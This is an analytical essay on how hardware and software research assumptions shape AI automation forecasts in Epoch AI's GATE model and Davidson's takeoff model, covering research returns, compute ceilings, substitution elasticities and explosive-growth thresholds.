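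Comparing the online model's ready-made scenarios doesn't isolate the effect of hardware if other settings change too. For example, Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, a review by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, describes the "95th percentile" scenario as much less aggressive than Greenblatt's median expectation. Greenblatt couldn't tell which parameters explained the difference, and was also unsure how much many of the model's details mattered, such as the computing used to run finished AI systems.

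Greenblatt's more fundamental criticism is that very capable AI might build chip factories much faster, or find ways to make chips without the existing supply chain. GATE's penalty for rapid expansion stays the same however capable AI becomes. If AI made factories much easier to build, physical computing could grow much faster even if H didn't change, and a test of research returns and ceilings would not capture this.

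Golub asked how the conclusions would change if progress followed a logistic curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off. This question bears more directly on the hardware equation, although Golub's example was software. For hardware, a logistic curve amounts to replacing GATE's logarithmic damping factor with the linear one. At the default ceiling, this makes a date twenty years away arrive about a year earlier. The change matters more at the lowest ceiling in GATE's range, where H would gain 2.29 orders of magnitude in twenty years instead of 1.65.

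Golub also warned that some of GATE's qualitative predictions might be fragile because the model treats AI's ability to substitute for human labour as fixed. AI that helps experienced workers at first might later replace them. That shift could change how much extra output automation produces, and therefore how much money is available for chips and research.

Epoch AI said in the *GATE* announcement that it was still working out how robust the findings were. It promised a more detailed technical paper on the model's predictions and said it would use feedback to decide which limitations to address first.

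### When a difference comes from the solver

Differences between GATE runs can also come from its solver rather than its assumptions. If the solver stops adjusting the planner's decisions too early, or settles on a plan that isn't the best, the automation date may be wrong. Two runs with different hardware settings might then give different dates because the solver came closer to the best plan in one of them.

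In the model's documentation, Epoch AI warns that predictions become unreliable in certain parameter ranges for this reason. It advises users who get an odd result to change the settings slightly and see whether the output changes a lot. Greenblatt tried one combination of settings for which the simulation never finished. Golub found the curves on the website too jagged, but raised this as a matter of presentation, not as evidence of a solver error.

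Solver errors are a problem for tests of hardware assumptions especially, because many of the expected effects are small. Varying the ceiling across its full range moves a date twenty years away by nine months, and a one-year solver error would hide or reverse that effect. Reading the date in whole years causes a similar problem, since a five-month shift might not show up or might look like a full year.

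A user can check for solver errors by running closely spaced settings instead of only the two extremes. If the ceiling rises in small steps from 1e21 to 1e25, the date should change gradually. A jump of several years between neighbouring values would suggest a solver error, although it could also reflect a real change in the planner's best strategy.

A stricter test is whether the planner's total well-being falls when the ceiling is raised and nothing else changes. The best achievable total can't fall, because the planner could keep the old spending plan and get at least as much computing from it. If the reported total does fall, the solver has missed a better plan, and the two dates don't reliably measure the ceiling's effect.

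## Why algorithmic progress usually outweighs hardware

Returns to software research, but not hardware research, are among the seven assumptions that most affect takeoff length in the Full Takeoff Model. This is despite hardware research having higher estimated returns. Davidson estimates that each doubling of cumulative research spending brings about five doublings of FLOP per dollar but only about 1.25 doublings of software efficiency.

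### Low returns, fast progress

A return measures progress relative to the growth of the research behind it, so it doesn't show how fast a technology improves. The return of 5.2 for chips reflects progress of 28% a year on cumulative research spending that grew by only 5.4% a year. For software, Davidson assumes a similar pace of progress, with S doubling every 2.5 years. At a return of 1.25, this implies that algorithms improved about as fast as chips because research spending on them grew by about 22% a year, four times the rate for chips.

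The 2.5-year doubling time is a cautious choice. Most measurements in particular fields showed algorithms doubling in efficiency every one to two years, but Davidson followed biological anchors in assuming slower progress for the algorithms that would train fully capable AI. Davidson estimates that assuming faster progress would bring automation forward by two to five years. The rule of thumb gives a similar answer. At half an order of magnitude a year, a target ten orders of magnitude away takes 20 years to reach. It would take about 19 years if S doubled every two years, and less than 15 if S doubled every year.

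*GATE* starts much closer to the measured pace. For algorithms, S initially grows at a continuously compounded 70% a year, which doubles it every year (0.30 orders of magnitude). For chips, H grows at 27.5% (0.12 orders of magnitude a year). The table shows what happens next if research spending stays constant, based on hand calculations with GATE's default exponents and ceilings, including a software ceiling of 1e4.

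| Years from the start | Total gain in S (orders of magnitude) | Total gain in H (orders of magnitude) | Growth of S at that point | Growth of H at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 70% | 27.5% |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.54 | 27% | 22% |
| 10 | 1.38 | 0.98 | 17% | 19% |
| 20 | 1.91 | 1.67 | 9% | 14% |

Chips start improving faster than algorithms after about eight years. Each doubling of S cuts its growth rate by 20%, before any effect of the ceiling, while each doubling of H cuts its growth rate by only 5%. The higher returns to hardware research come too late to have much effect on an automation date within the next decade.

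GATE may overstate how much algorithmic progress slows. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) projects a further 1,000-fold gain in the efficiency of training algorithms over ten years, assuming algorithms keep improving in the same proportion to computing as before. GATE's default settings give a 24-fold gain if spending stays constant. A tenfold research budget would raise that only to about 80-fold, even without a ceiling, because the spending exponent is low.

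Forecasts are also more sensitive to errors in the assumed returns when returns are low. At returns of 1.25, each doubling of S takes 74% more research than the one before, so difficulty builds within a few years. If the true figure were 2.5, each doubling would take only 32% more. In GATE's equation without a ceiling, that change raises the ten-year gain in S from 1.6 to 2.0 orders of magnitude, a gain of about 11 months. For chips, difficulty builds so slowly that nearly tripling the long-run returns gains only about six months over twenty years.

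When Davidson's model came out, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued for setting software returns at 2.5 rather than 1.25 because he thought 2.5 fit the historical evidence better. He also lowered the training requirement to 3e29 FLOP and the effective FLOP gap to two orders of magnitude, and the model then reached full automation in mid-2028. That run doesn't isolate the effect of software returns, because the training requirement also fell by more than six orders of magnitude.

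### GATE's software settings

Epoch AI derived GATE's software exponents the same way as the hardware ones. The spending exponent is again 0.14. The difficulty exponent is 0.32, which is the labour exponent of 0.4 divided by returns of 1.25. Erdil and colleagues found that returns figure across several kinds of software, including computer vision and chess. The software equation has the same mismatch between labour and money as the hardware equation, so the actual long-run ratio is 0.14 / 0.32, or 0.44.

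Spending on software research starts at $5 billion a year. This figure assumes 50,000 AI researchers at $100,000 each, so it leaves out the computing they use for experiments. The paper's heading gives $10 billion, but its calculation, parameter table and scaling constant use $5 billion. The table also swaps the default and lower limit for the spending exponent, listing 0.0625 as the default and 0.14 as the lower limit.

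Extra money has more effect on software research because its starting budget is small. Adding $5 billion doubles that budget and raises the growth of S from 70% to 77% a year. Adding the same amount to hardware research increases its $100 billion budget by 5% and raises the growth of H from 27.5% to 27.7%. The advantage shrinks as the software budget grows, but it gives GATE's planner a strong reason to expand software research first.

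The software ceiling is less certain. The parameter table sets the highest possible S at 1e4 and the accompanying text sets it at 1e5. Epoch AI used three rough arguments:

- An estimate of the smallest model that could classify a standard set of images suggests that a leading image classifier could have used ten orders of magnitude less computing.
- Cotra's estimate of the computing that a human brain does in its first 30 years is 12 orders of magnitude below Davidson's training requirement.
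- Algorithms gained about four orders of magnitude between 2014 and 2025, and Epoch AI thought another four more likely than not.

Both default ceilings are close to the smallest of these figures. Choosing 1e5 instead of 1e4 adds 0.04 orders of magnitude over ten years and 0.08 over twenty, which brings automation forward by one or two months.

By hand calculation, varying the software ceiling across GATE's full range, from 50 to 1e8, changes the ten-year gain in S by 0.37 orders of magnitude, or about nine months, and the twenty-year gain by 0.70, or about 17 months, nearly twice the effect of the full range of hardware ceilings. The software ceiling matters more because S starts closer to its ceiling than hardware does and approaches it faster.

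### Better algorithms run on old chips

Algorithms also have an advantage because they improve chips already in use. The equation for effective compute in *GATE*, divided by the existing amount, shows how this works:

growth of effective compute = growth of S − 30% + (dollars of new chips × H) / installed computing

Here "dollars of new chips" means their list price, before the extra cost of expanding quickly, and the 30% is the yearly rate at which old chips drop out of the stock. Doubling S immediately doubles effective compute, but doubling H doubles only the last term and leaves the existing stock unchanged.

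The benefit of better chips then arrives as new purchases replace and outnumber the old stock. If the world buys just enough chips to replace the ones it loses, a sudden doubling of H raises total computing by 26% after one year and by 50% after 2.3 years. If the stock is already tripling every year, the same improvement raises total computing by 75% within a year, compared with what it would otherwise have been. (Both cases assume that spending stays on its earlier path and that chips sell at list price.)

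The stock of AI computing has recently grown at about that faster rate. Epoch AI estimates that it tripled worldwide in 2025, so at least two-thirds of the computing installed at the end of that year came from chips less than a year old. Epoch AI's earlier estimate was 3.3-fold growth a year since 2022. Better software has the advantage of also improving old chips, but this advantage is therefore smaller today than it would be in a mature industry.

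The effect on dates is a lag. Suppose the yearly gain in H rises from 0.12 to 0.24 orders of magnitude. With the stock tripling each year, installed computing lags by about nine months, a loss of 0.09 orders of magnitude, or about two months of progress. If the stock weren't growing, the lag would be more than three years and the loss about ten months of progress.

The depreciation rate comes from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. Its 18,688 GPUs failed after 2.8 years on average, though replacements installed in 2017 often lasted more than three years. If AI chips last longer than Titan's, the world will have more computing power but will replace old designs more slowly. Faster depreciation narrows the gap between hardware and software research but leaves less computing power overall.

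Expanding chip production also takes time, which GATE represents by making rapid expansion expensive. Epoch AI based the timescale on 635 chip factories built between 1990 and 2020, which took an average of 1.6 to 2.2 years to go from construction to production, depending on the region. It assumed that costs rise with the fourth power of the expansion rate, compared with the second power for ordinary capital, because chipmaking depends on specialised machines and materials. Data centres add another delay, as a gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

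The Full Takeoff Model includes a direct delay between the design of a chip and its commercial release. Davidson's best guess is one year, with a slow case of 2.5 years for designs that need a new factory and a fast case of no delay for designs that existing production lines can make. Adding one year to the nine-month lag raises the time lost in the example above from two months to about five.

Algorithmic improvements avoid most of the production delay that new chips face. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that developers can use a better training method in their next training run and a better way of running AI immediately. This difference matters most near the end of the simulation. With a one-year production delay, a chip design finished six months before full automation can't affect the date, but an algorithm finished at the same time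 can.

### Research that needs no new factories

Once AI can do research, better algorithms can lead to more research on algorithms. If S doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers to look for further improvements. This loop speeds up if the returns to software research are above one and slows down if they are below one.

Take the simplest case, in which AI does all the research, the number of chips is fixed, and researchers don't get in each other's way. With returns of r, each doubling of S takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but twice as many AI researchers are available to do it. The time per doubling therefore changes by a factor of

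2^(1/r) / 2

The table applies this formula to several estimates. The last column shows how long S would take to grow 10,000-fold, GATE's default limit, if the first doubling took one month.

| Returns to software research (r) | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for a 10,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 4 years |
| 1.07 | 4% shorter | 10 months |
| 1.25 | 13% shorter | 6 or 7 months |
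| 2.5 | 34% shorter | 3 months |

Davidson expects the first doubling after full automation to take a month or less, because AI would increase the research effort more than tenfold. He thinks software progress would more likely than not keep accelerating after that. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives such acceleration roughly even odds. Estimates from various kinds of software usually put returns above one, though sometimes only slightly.

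The newest estimate of returns, about 1.07, is very close to the threshold. It comes from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which compares growth in efficiency with growth in research staff at AI companies. Efficiency grew by 0.92 log points a year, a pooled estimate from four sources, while staff grew by 0.86 (a doubling is 0.69 log points). The most direct source measures the fall in computing needed to reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions. It gives efficiency growth of 1.17 log points a year, which would make returns about 1.36, but it relies on a small set of models over a short period.

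Such estimates may be too high for a world where only the number of researchers grows. AI companies also gave their staff far more computing for experiments, which may have produced some of the gains. In the Full Takeoff Model, computing for experiments has the same role as machines in chip research, and a shortage can hold back progress. Davidson also notes that researchers might have to repeat training runs that last several months.

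By the same formula, a hardware loop should be much stronger. At returns of 5.2, each doubling of H would take 43% less time than the last. But a better chip design doesn't add AI researchers until a factory makes the chips and someone installs them. If that takes a year, ten rounds of improvement take a decade, however quickly AI finds the designs. Software can go through ten rounds without new equipment. AI could shorten the hardware delay by raising the output of existing factories or helping to build new ones, and Davidson expects it to do both before full automation.

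The complete loop begins only when AI can do all the research, which is too late to affect the automation date, but a partial loop starts earlier and does affect it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that work on algorithms may be among the first to be automated, because it is mostly standard research and engineering. There are signs that this has begun. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents was recently doubling about every month, though the researchers' output may have grown much less.

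This feedback explains much of software's importance in Davidson's model but little of it in GATE, where AI speeds up research only by making the world richer.

### The range of software estimates

Researchers also disagree more about the pace of algorithmic progress than of chip progress. The table lists recent estimates of how much less computing power developers need each year to get the same result.

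| Source | Yearly gain | Orders of magnitude per year |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) | 2- to 6-fold | 0.30–0.78 |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | about 3-fold | 0.48 |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | 2.5-fold | 0.40 |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) | 2.2-fold | 0.35 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), median | about 10-fold | 1.0 |

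The 10-fold figure is the least reliable. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* looks for pairs of models where the newer one matches the older one with less training, and the results for individual pairs range from 2-fold to 400-fold a year. There are few such pairs, and the paper calls the method "quite unreliable".

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found a total gain of about 3,360-fold over a decade, compared with 22,000-fold in a 2024 study. Spread over ten years, those totals differ by only 0.08 orders of magnitude a year. More important for forecasts is where the gain came from. The switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 72% of it on a logarithmic scale, and everything else adds up to about tenfold. The paper puts hardware progress over ten years at 32-fold. Without that one switch, algorithms would have improved more slowly than chips, so a forecast of fast software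 progress depends partly on whether researchers will find something comparable. (The gains also depend on the size of the training run.)

Epoch AI's 90% interval for chips is 36% to 66% a year, or 0.13 to 0.22 orders of magnitude a year. Over ten years, the ends of that interval differ by 0.9 orders of magnitude, while the ends of the range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* differ by 4.8.

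This uncertainty makes modelled dates more sensitive to software assumptions, which is a reason to study software more closely, but it doesn't make algorithms contribute more to progress. If researchers knew that S would keep growing at exactly 0.30 orders of magnitude a year, a sensitivity test would no longer need to vary that rate, and software might drop out of the ranking. Algorithms would still contribute more than twice as much as GATE's initial 0.12 from chips, run on old hardware and improve without new factories. Their high growth rate would remain a reason to expect automation sooner.

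GATE lets the difficulty exponent vary 10-fold for software and 100-fold for hardware, and the starting budget vary 25-fold for software and 100-fold for hardware. Software's difficulty exponent still has a larger effect than hardware's, despite its narrower range. Varying it from 0.1 to 1 changes the ten-year gain in S by 1.4 orders of magnitude without a ceiling, while the whole hardware range changes the gain in H by 0.6. Software progress starts out faster, so the same percentage slowdown reduces its gain by more.

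### Better chips or more chips

Most of the growth in the world's AI computing power has come from buying more chips, so the speed of that growth can make chip research seem more important than it is. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or 0.40 orders of magnitude, after growing about sixfold in 2023. Performance per dollar grew 49% a year, or 0.17 orders of magnitude. If both rates cover the same period, increased spending accounts for the other 0.23 orders of magnitude a year.

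They don't cover exactly the same period, because the performance series ends in 2025. The quarterly sales data behind that series make it possible to compare both over the same period. Between the last quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, according to Epoch AI, spending on the chips it tracks rose 3.9-fold, from $15.5 billion to $60.1 billion in 2025 dollars, and performance per dollar rose 2.6-fold. The amount of computing sold therefore rose tenfold. Measured in orders of magnitude, 59% of that growth came from spending and 41% from performance per dollar.

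Hardware accounts for a larger share of progress when performance is measured per chip rather than per dollar. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year, with the number of chips and performance per chip each growing 1.6-fold. But part of the gain per chip comes from selling bigger, more expensive chips. Nvidia's GB300 performs about 200 times as well as the P100 did in 2016, but costs 5.5 times as much after inflation. GATE's H includes only the gain in performance per dollar.

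H omits some hardware progress. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If most of the difference came from chips better suited to running agents, a count of peak operations would understate hardware progress.

For the largest training runs, spending matters even more. *Trends in AI* reports that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while training costs have grown 3.5-fold. Cheaper computing accounts for the remaining factor of 1.4. The next table adds algorithmic progress at threefold a year and shows how a date ten years away would change if each source's growth rate, measured in orders of magnitude, were halved.

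| Source of growth | Yearly gain | Orders of magnitude per year | Delay if it grew half as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on training | 3.5-fold | 0.54 | 3 years |
| Algorithms | 3-fold | 0.48 | 2.5 years |
| Cheaper computing | 1.4-fold | 0.15 | 8 or 9 months |

Cheaper computing accounts for only about 13% of the total, so even a large error in the chip forecast has a limited effect. The delay estimates exclude feedback from automation.

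Spending on training can't keep growing at this rate indefinitely. Cloud companies' capital spending has quadrupled since the release of GPT-4 in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), but training runs have grown even faster by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Once that share stops rising, the largest run can grow only as fast as the total supply of computing. If that supply grew by 0.40 orders of magnitude a year, the recent rate for chip sales, and algorithms kept improving threefold a year, algorithms would account for more than half of the growth in effective compute and better chips for about a fifth.

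## When hardware assumptions decide the result

Hardware assumptions can matter more than software ones if full automation needs more computing than algorithms and spending can supply, if algorithms can't improve without more computing, or once AI does much of the research itself.

### A budget in orders of magnitude

The largest training run at the start of 2025 used about 5e25 FLOP. If full automation takes 1e36 FLOP, effective compute has to grow by 10.3 orders of magnitude. Under GATE's default software ceiling, algorithms can supply four of these, which leaves 6.3 for chips and spending. Under the lowest software ceiling in the paper's range, a 50-fold gain, algorithms can supply only 1.7, which leaves 8.6 for chips and spending.

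Spending also has a limit, which Davidson assumes is about 1% of world output for the largest run. At GATE's starting prices, the chips for a 5e25 FLOP run cost about $50 million if they run at full speed for a year. One percent of world output, $1.1 trillion, would buy 22,000 times as many chips, a gain of 4.3 orders of magnitude. Any further increase in compute has to come from better chips.

| Training requirement (FLOP) | Largest gain from algorithms | Needed from chips and spending (orders of magnitude) | Needed from better chips alone, at maximum spending | Physical size of the final run (FLOP) |
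|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e36 | 10,000-fold | 6.3 | 2.0 | 1e32 |
| 1e36 | 50-fold | 8.6 | 4.3 | 2e34 |
| 1e30 | 10,000-fold | 0.3 | 0 | 1e26 |
| 1e30 | 50-fold | 2.6 | 0 | 2e28 |

In the second row, the hardware ceiling decides whether full automation happens at all. GATE's lowest ceiling allows chips to gain only three orders of magnitude, so the run never becomes large enough. The default ceiling allows five, but progress slows so much on the way that gaining 4.3 takes about 80 years at GATE's starting pace of research. The highest ceiling cuts this to about 55 years. In the first row, the same three ceilings give about 27, 21 and 19 years. (These are hand calculations in which research doesn't get harder and algorithms and spending reach their limits in the meantime.)

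Letting a trained system compute for longer on each task reduces how much chips need to improve. GATE allows 2.5 orders of magnitude for this, which removes the need for better chips in the first row and cuts it to 1.8 orders of magnitude in the second. But with a training requirement of 1e41, the top of GATE's range, chips still have to supply about 4.5 orders of magnitude, even with this allowance and the default software ceiling.

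A requirement of 1e30 is below GATE's range but close to what some forecasters expect, including Kokotajlo, who used 3e29. At this level, hardware progress has little effect on the date. If recent trends in training budgets, algorithms and the price of computing continued, the largest training run would reach 1e30 in about 3.7 years, compared with 4.2 years if chips stopped improving today. Even if algorithms stopped improving after a 50-fold gain, a halt in chip progress would delay the date by only about a year.

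GATE leaves out a hardware limit that is relevant to the table's last column. *GATE* cites work by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, which found that the time needed to move data can severely limit training runs beyond about 1e28 to 1e31 physical FLOP. Both runs for the 1e36 requirement are larger than that. Improving H wouldn't remove this limit, because H measures the price of arithmetic, not the speed of communication.

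The software ceiling is uncertain enough to change the budget. Epoch AI puts the top of the ceiling's range at 1e12 in GATE's online documentation, compared with 1e8 in the paper. At 1e12, algorithms alone could cover all 10.3 orders of magnitude.

In the same documentation, Epoch AI lists the returns to hardware research among the four parameters that matter most in GATE, along with the returns to software research, the training requirement and the FLOP gap. Davidson's ranking for the Full Takeoff Model omits hardware returns. The disagreement may not be real, because Epoch AI based its list on experience with the model and had yet to provide a sensitivity analysis. But GATE starts further from its target, so it depends more on chip improvements.

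### The same number on two baselines

A 2025 training run counts for more on Davidson's 2020 baseline than on GATE's early-2025 baseline, because algorithms improved in between. Five years of algorithmic progress adds 0.6 orders of magnitude at Davidson's cautious rate of one doubling every 2.5 years, and 2.0 at the 0.4 orders of magnitude a year that Epoch AI cites for language models and computer vision. A 5e25 run is therefore between 8.3 and 9.7 orders of magnitude short of Davidson's 1e36, rather than 10.3. Four of those are still to come from algorithms, which leaves between 4.3 and 5.7 for chips and spending.

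A user who enters Davidson's figure in GATE without converting it counts those five years of progress twice. At half an order of magnitude a year, this mistake delays automation by one to four years, more than most of the hardware settings do. Software ceilings also need converting, because the argument from the human brain that allows 12 orders of magnitude of software progress starts from Davidson's 2020 baseline. Only 10.0 to 11.4 would remain in 2025.

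### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

The budget treats algorithms and computing as separate sources of progress. But if researchers need more computing to find better algorithms, slow hardware progress also slows progress in algorithms.

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a guest post in Epoch AI's newsletter, describes a test of this idea at the University of Chicago's XLab. The team first reviewed successive versions of well-documented language models, including the GPT, LLaMA and DeepSeek families. They called an improvement "compute-independent" if it helped small models and kept helping larger ones, and "compute-dependent" if it helped only with large amounts of compute.

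They then tried several improvements on a version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters, about a ninth of the full model's size. For each one, they measured how much extra computing the model would need without it to predict text equally well. Together, three compute-independent improvements had the same effect as using 3.5 times as much computing, or 0.54 orders of magnitude. Multi-query attention, which saves memory in large models, gave no training gain.

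Josephson cites 10- to 50-fold gains from the transformer at large scale. He estimates that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the total historical gain. He bases that share mainly on the literature, because an experiment at one small size can't show how a gain changes with scale. Nearly all the compute-dependent advances the team found were the transformer and its derivatives, so the estimate also depends heavily on one invention. The tests covered only the first stage of training, with fixed data, and not later fine-tuning or techniques for running a finished model.

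Davidson objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. Algorithmic progress also hasn't slowed, although fewer developers can afford runs at the frontier. Josephson replies that "small" experiments at leading companies now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, enough to reveal many of the effects that matter. This reply weakens the case for a strict bottleneck because it implies that developers don't need a full-size run to test each idea, though they still need far more computing than they did a few years ago.

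DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from a company with limited access to the best chips, fits both views. Its final training run took 2.8 million GPU-hours, while Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. Better algorithms made up for scarce hardware, but according to Josephson, the most important algorithms work best with large amounts of compute.

As a rough upper limit, if algorithmic progress slowed by the same proportion as the growth of physical computing, halving the pace at which computing gets cheaper would delay a date ten years away by about 14 months instead of eight. Chips would still matter less than spending, which would then drive algorithmic progress too.

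### Can researchers replace experiments?

The question becomes more important when AI can supply almost unlimited research labour. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily AI companies can substitute researchers for the computing used in experiments, measured by the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is above one, extra researchers can largely make up for missing computing, but if it is below one, a shortage of computing eventually limits research however many researchers there are.

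Suppose labour and computing start with equal weight and a company gets ten times as many researchers but no more computing. Research effort rises 4.6-fold if σ = 2.6, 1.8-fold if σ = 0.5, and not at all if σ = 0. At σ = 0.5, no number of extra researchers could more than double research effort without more computing.

Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. They compared each company's research computing per employee with the price of labour relative to computing. Companies used much more computing per employee as it became cheaper, giving an estimated σ of 2.58 (standard error 0.34).

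Their second version assumes that useful experiments have to grow with the largest models, so it counts the near-frontier experiments a company can run instead of its total research computing. Each experiment needed more computing as models grew, and the estimate fell to −0.10 (standard error 0.18). The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

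We can't tell from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had one reported figure for the split between research and training computing, a ratio of 1 to 3 at OpenAI in 2024, and applied it to every company in every year. The number of frontier experiments therefore never changes in their data, so they warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong". The first estimate uses better data, but if it were correct, adding the size of training runs to the regression shouldn't have changed the result.

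With a fixed stock of chips, whether automated software research can keep accelerating depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing and research labour. If σ is above one, acceleration requires a research return ratio above one, as in the simple loop without bottlenecks. If σ is exactly one, the ratio has to be higher because it is multiplied by labour's share of research effort. At a ratio of 1.25, that share would have to be above 80%. If σ is below one, research would have to get easier as algorithms improve, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible. Algorithmic progress would then depend on a growing supply of computing, and therefore on chips and spending.

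*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* also says that experiments could be a strong bottleneck, but its model leaves them out. At the paper's estimated ratio of about 1.07, even a mild shortage of computing power could stop the acceleration.

### Growth when AI also designs the chips

Hardware returns matter most when AI improves both algorithms and chips. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) combines the two in a model of the whole economy. In the model, the supply of AI labour is software efficiency multiplied by the number of chips and the quality of each chip. AI labour does a share of the work in general research, production, software research and hardware research. Better algorithms and chips increase the supply of AI labour, which speeds up further research, and higher output pays for more chips.

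Growth becomes explosive, with output heading towards infinity in a finite time, if

0.5 f_A + f_Y + f_S + 5 f_h > 1

Each f is the share of tasks that AI does: f_A in general research, f_Y in production, f_S in software research and f_h in hardware research. The weights on software and hardware research are their research return ratios. The hardware ratio is about 5. The software ratio is rounded to 1, based on estimates of 0.825 from the chess program Stockfish and about 1.3 from other programs. Automating a given share of hardware research therefore contributes about five times as much as automating the same share of software research.

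The next table shows how the threshold depends on hardware returns, with the other weights unchanged.

| Returns to hardware research | Share of tasks AI must do, if equal in all four areas | Share if AI does only hardware research |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1 | 10% | 14% |
| 5 | 13% | 20% |
| 1.8 | 23% | 56% |
| 1 | 29% | 100% |

Raising hardware returns from 4.3 to 7.1, the range in Davidson's historical data, lowers the equal-share threshold from 15% to 10% automation. Raising software returns from 0.825 to 1.3 changes it by only about one percentage point, so hardware returns matter more than software returns here, which is the reverse of the usual order. Using GATE's ratio of 1.8 instead of 5 would almost double the threshold.

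A small amount of hardware automation might be enough for explosive growth. In a simulation in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find explosive growth within six years if AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other areas. With the 2025 weights and the Stockfish estimate, that combination adds up to about 1.15, but removing the 5% of hardware research lowers the sum to 0.90, below the threshold.

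The threshold doesn't give a date, and the 2025 model leaves out much of what slows hardware progress. It includes no construction time for factories and no extra cost for rapid expansion. It also assumes that plentiful inputs can always make up for scarce ones. In the 2026 paper, bottlenecks don't overturn the result if AI takes over tasks quickly enough.

Researchers disagree about whether better algorithms let a company run more experiments. Davidson and colleagues suggest that algorithms twice as efficient would allow twice as many experiments, which would ease a shortage of computing. Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms also make the frontier model proportionally more demanding. If experiments have to keep up with the frontier, the company can't run more of them unless it increases research computing relative to training computing.

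Empirical work on the combined loops has barely started. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists separate research sectors for software, hardware and data as a future extension of its model. It also leaves to future work an estimate of the condition for self-sustaining acceleration with economic feedback included.

### How far growth goes after full automation

The threshold depends on returns staying constant, which physical ceilings prevent from lasting forever. These ceilings have little effect on when rapid growth starts, because progress is still far from them, but they have a large effect on where it ends.

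Suppose AI makes hardware research ten times faster than GATE's starting pace, and H starts from its 2025 value. After one year, H has gained 0.98 orders of magnitude under the lowest ceiling and 1.10 under the highest, so a dollar buys about 30% more computing under the highest ceiling. After ten years, the gains are 2.9 and 5.7 orders of magnitude, and a dollar buys about 600 times as much computing under the highest ceiling as under the lowest.

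A ceiling on software progress can also decide the result. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) models fully automated software research in which each improvement speeds up the next. Software has to double about 8.5 times before its growth rate rises tenfold. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, matching the recent pace of progress in training algorithms, a hand calculation puts all 8.5 at about 17 months. That is a gain of 2.6 orders of magnitude, which fits under GATE's default software ceiling. The lowest ceiling allows fewer than six doublings, so growth would level off before its rate rose tenfold.

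Epoch AI warns in GATE's documentation that the model is likely to make poor predictions "close to and after full automation". Training is valuable in GATE mainly because it lets AI do more of a fixed list of tasks. Once AI can do all of them, the planner stops training new systems, although in reality more capable systems might do valuable work that no human can.

*GATE* also holds constant all technology outside AI hardware and software. Models of this kind often predict that growth will level off after full automation, and Epoch AI wants to test whether they would still predict this if AI also sped up other research. Adding that research to GATE could produce explosive growth, which the model's method of choosing investments can't easily handle. A levelling-off in GATE's output therefore shouldn't count as evidence that a hardware ceiling has taken effect.

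If automation is easy, chips can also matter more after it than before it. Davidson notes that if training requires less than 1e28 FLOP, the world may not have enough computing power to run the many AI copies needed to speed up research. Hardware would then have little influence on the automation date but would limit what AI could do next.

### Takeoff length and the automation date

The effect of hardware on takeoff length depends on the effective FLOP gap. In Davidson's simplified calculation, developers cross about one order of magnitude of the gap by giving the largest training run a bigger share of the world's chips. They cross the rest at about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, of which better chips initially contribute about 0.1. The table shows how takeoff length changes if chips improve half as fast. The last column assumes that AI's help with research makes takeoff 2.5 times faster,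 as in Davidson's simulations.

| Effective FLOP gap (orders of magnitude) | Takeoff with human research only | Added time if chips improve half as fast | Added time with AI's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 years | 4 months | 2 months |
| 4 | 7.5 years | 13 months | 5 months |
| 8 | 17.5 years | 2.5 years | 1 year |

When the gap is narrow, slower chip progress can delay the automation date by years but hardly lengthens takeoff. More of the delay falls within takeoff when the gap is wide.

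A low hardware ceiling slows progress more during takeoff than before it. Once H has grown by 1.5 orders of magnitude, GATE's damping factor has fallen to 0.50 under the lowest ceiling and 0.79 under the highest. Chips then improve about a third more slowly under the lowest ceiling, at the point when AI is starting to speed up research.

In Davidson's random runs, chips improve as fast as algorithms until late in takeoff. Two years before full automation, the median doubling time is 1.2 years for both, and algorithms improve faster only in the final year. That result depends on new chip designs reaching the market quickly. The median takeoff lasts 2.9 years, so if a design needs a new factory and takes 2.5 years to go on sale, only designs from the first five months can shorten the takeoff.
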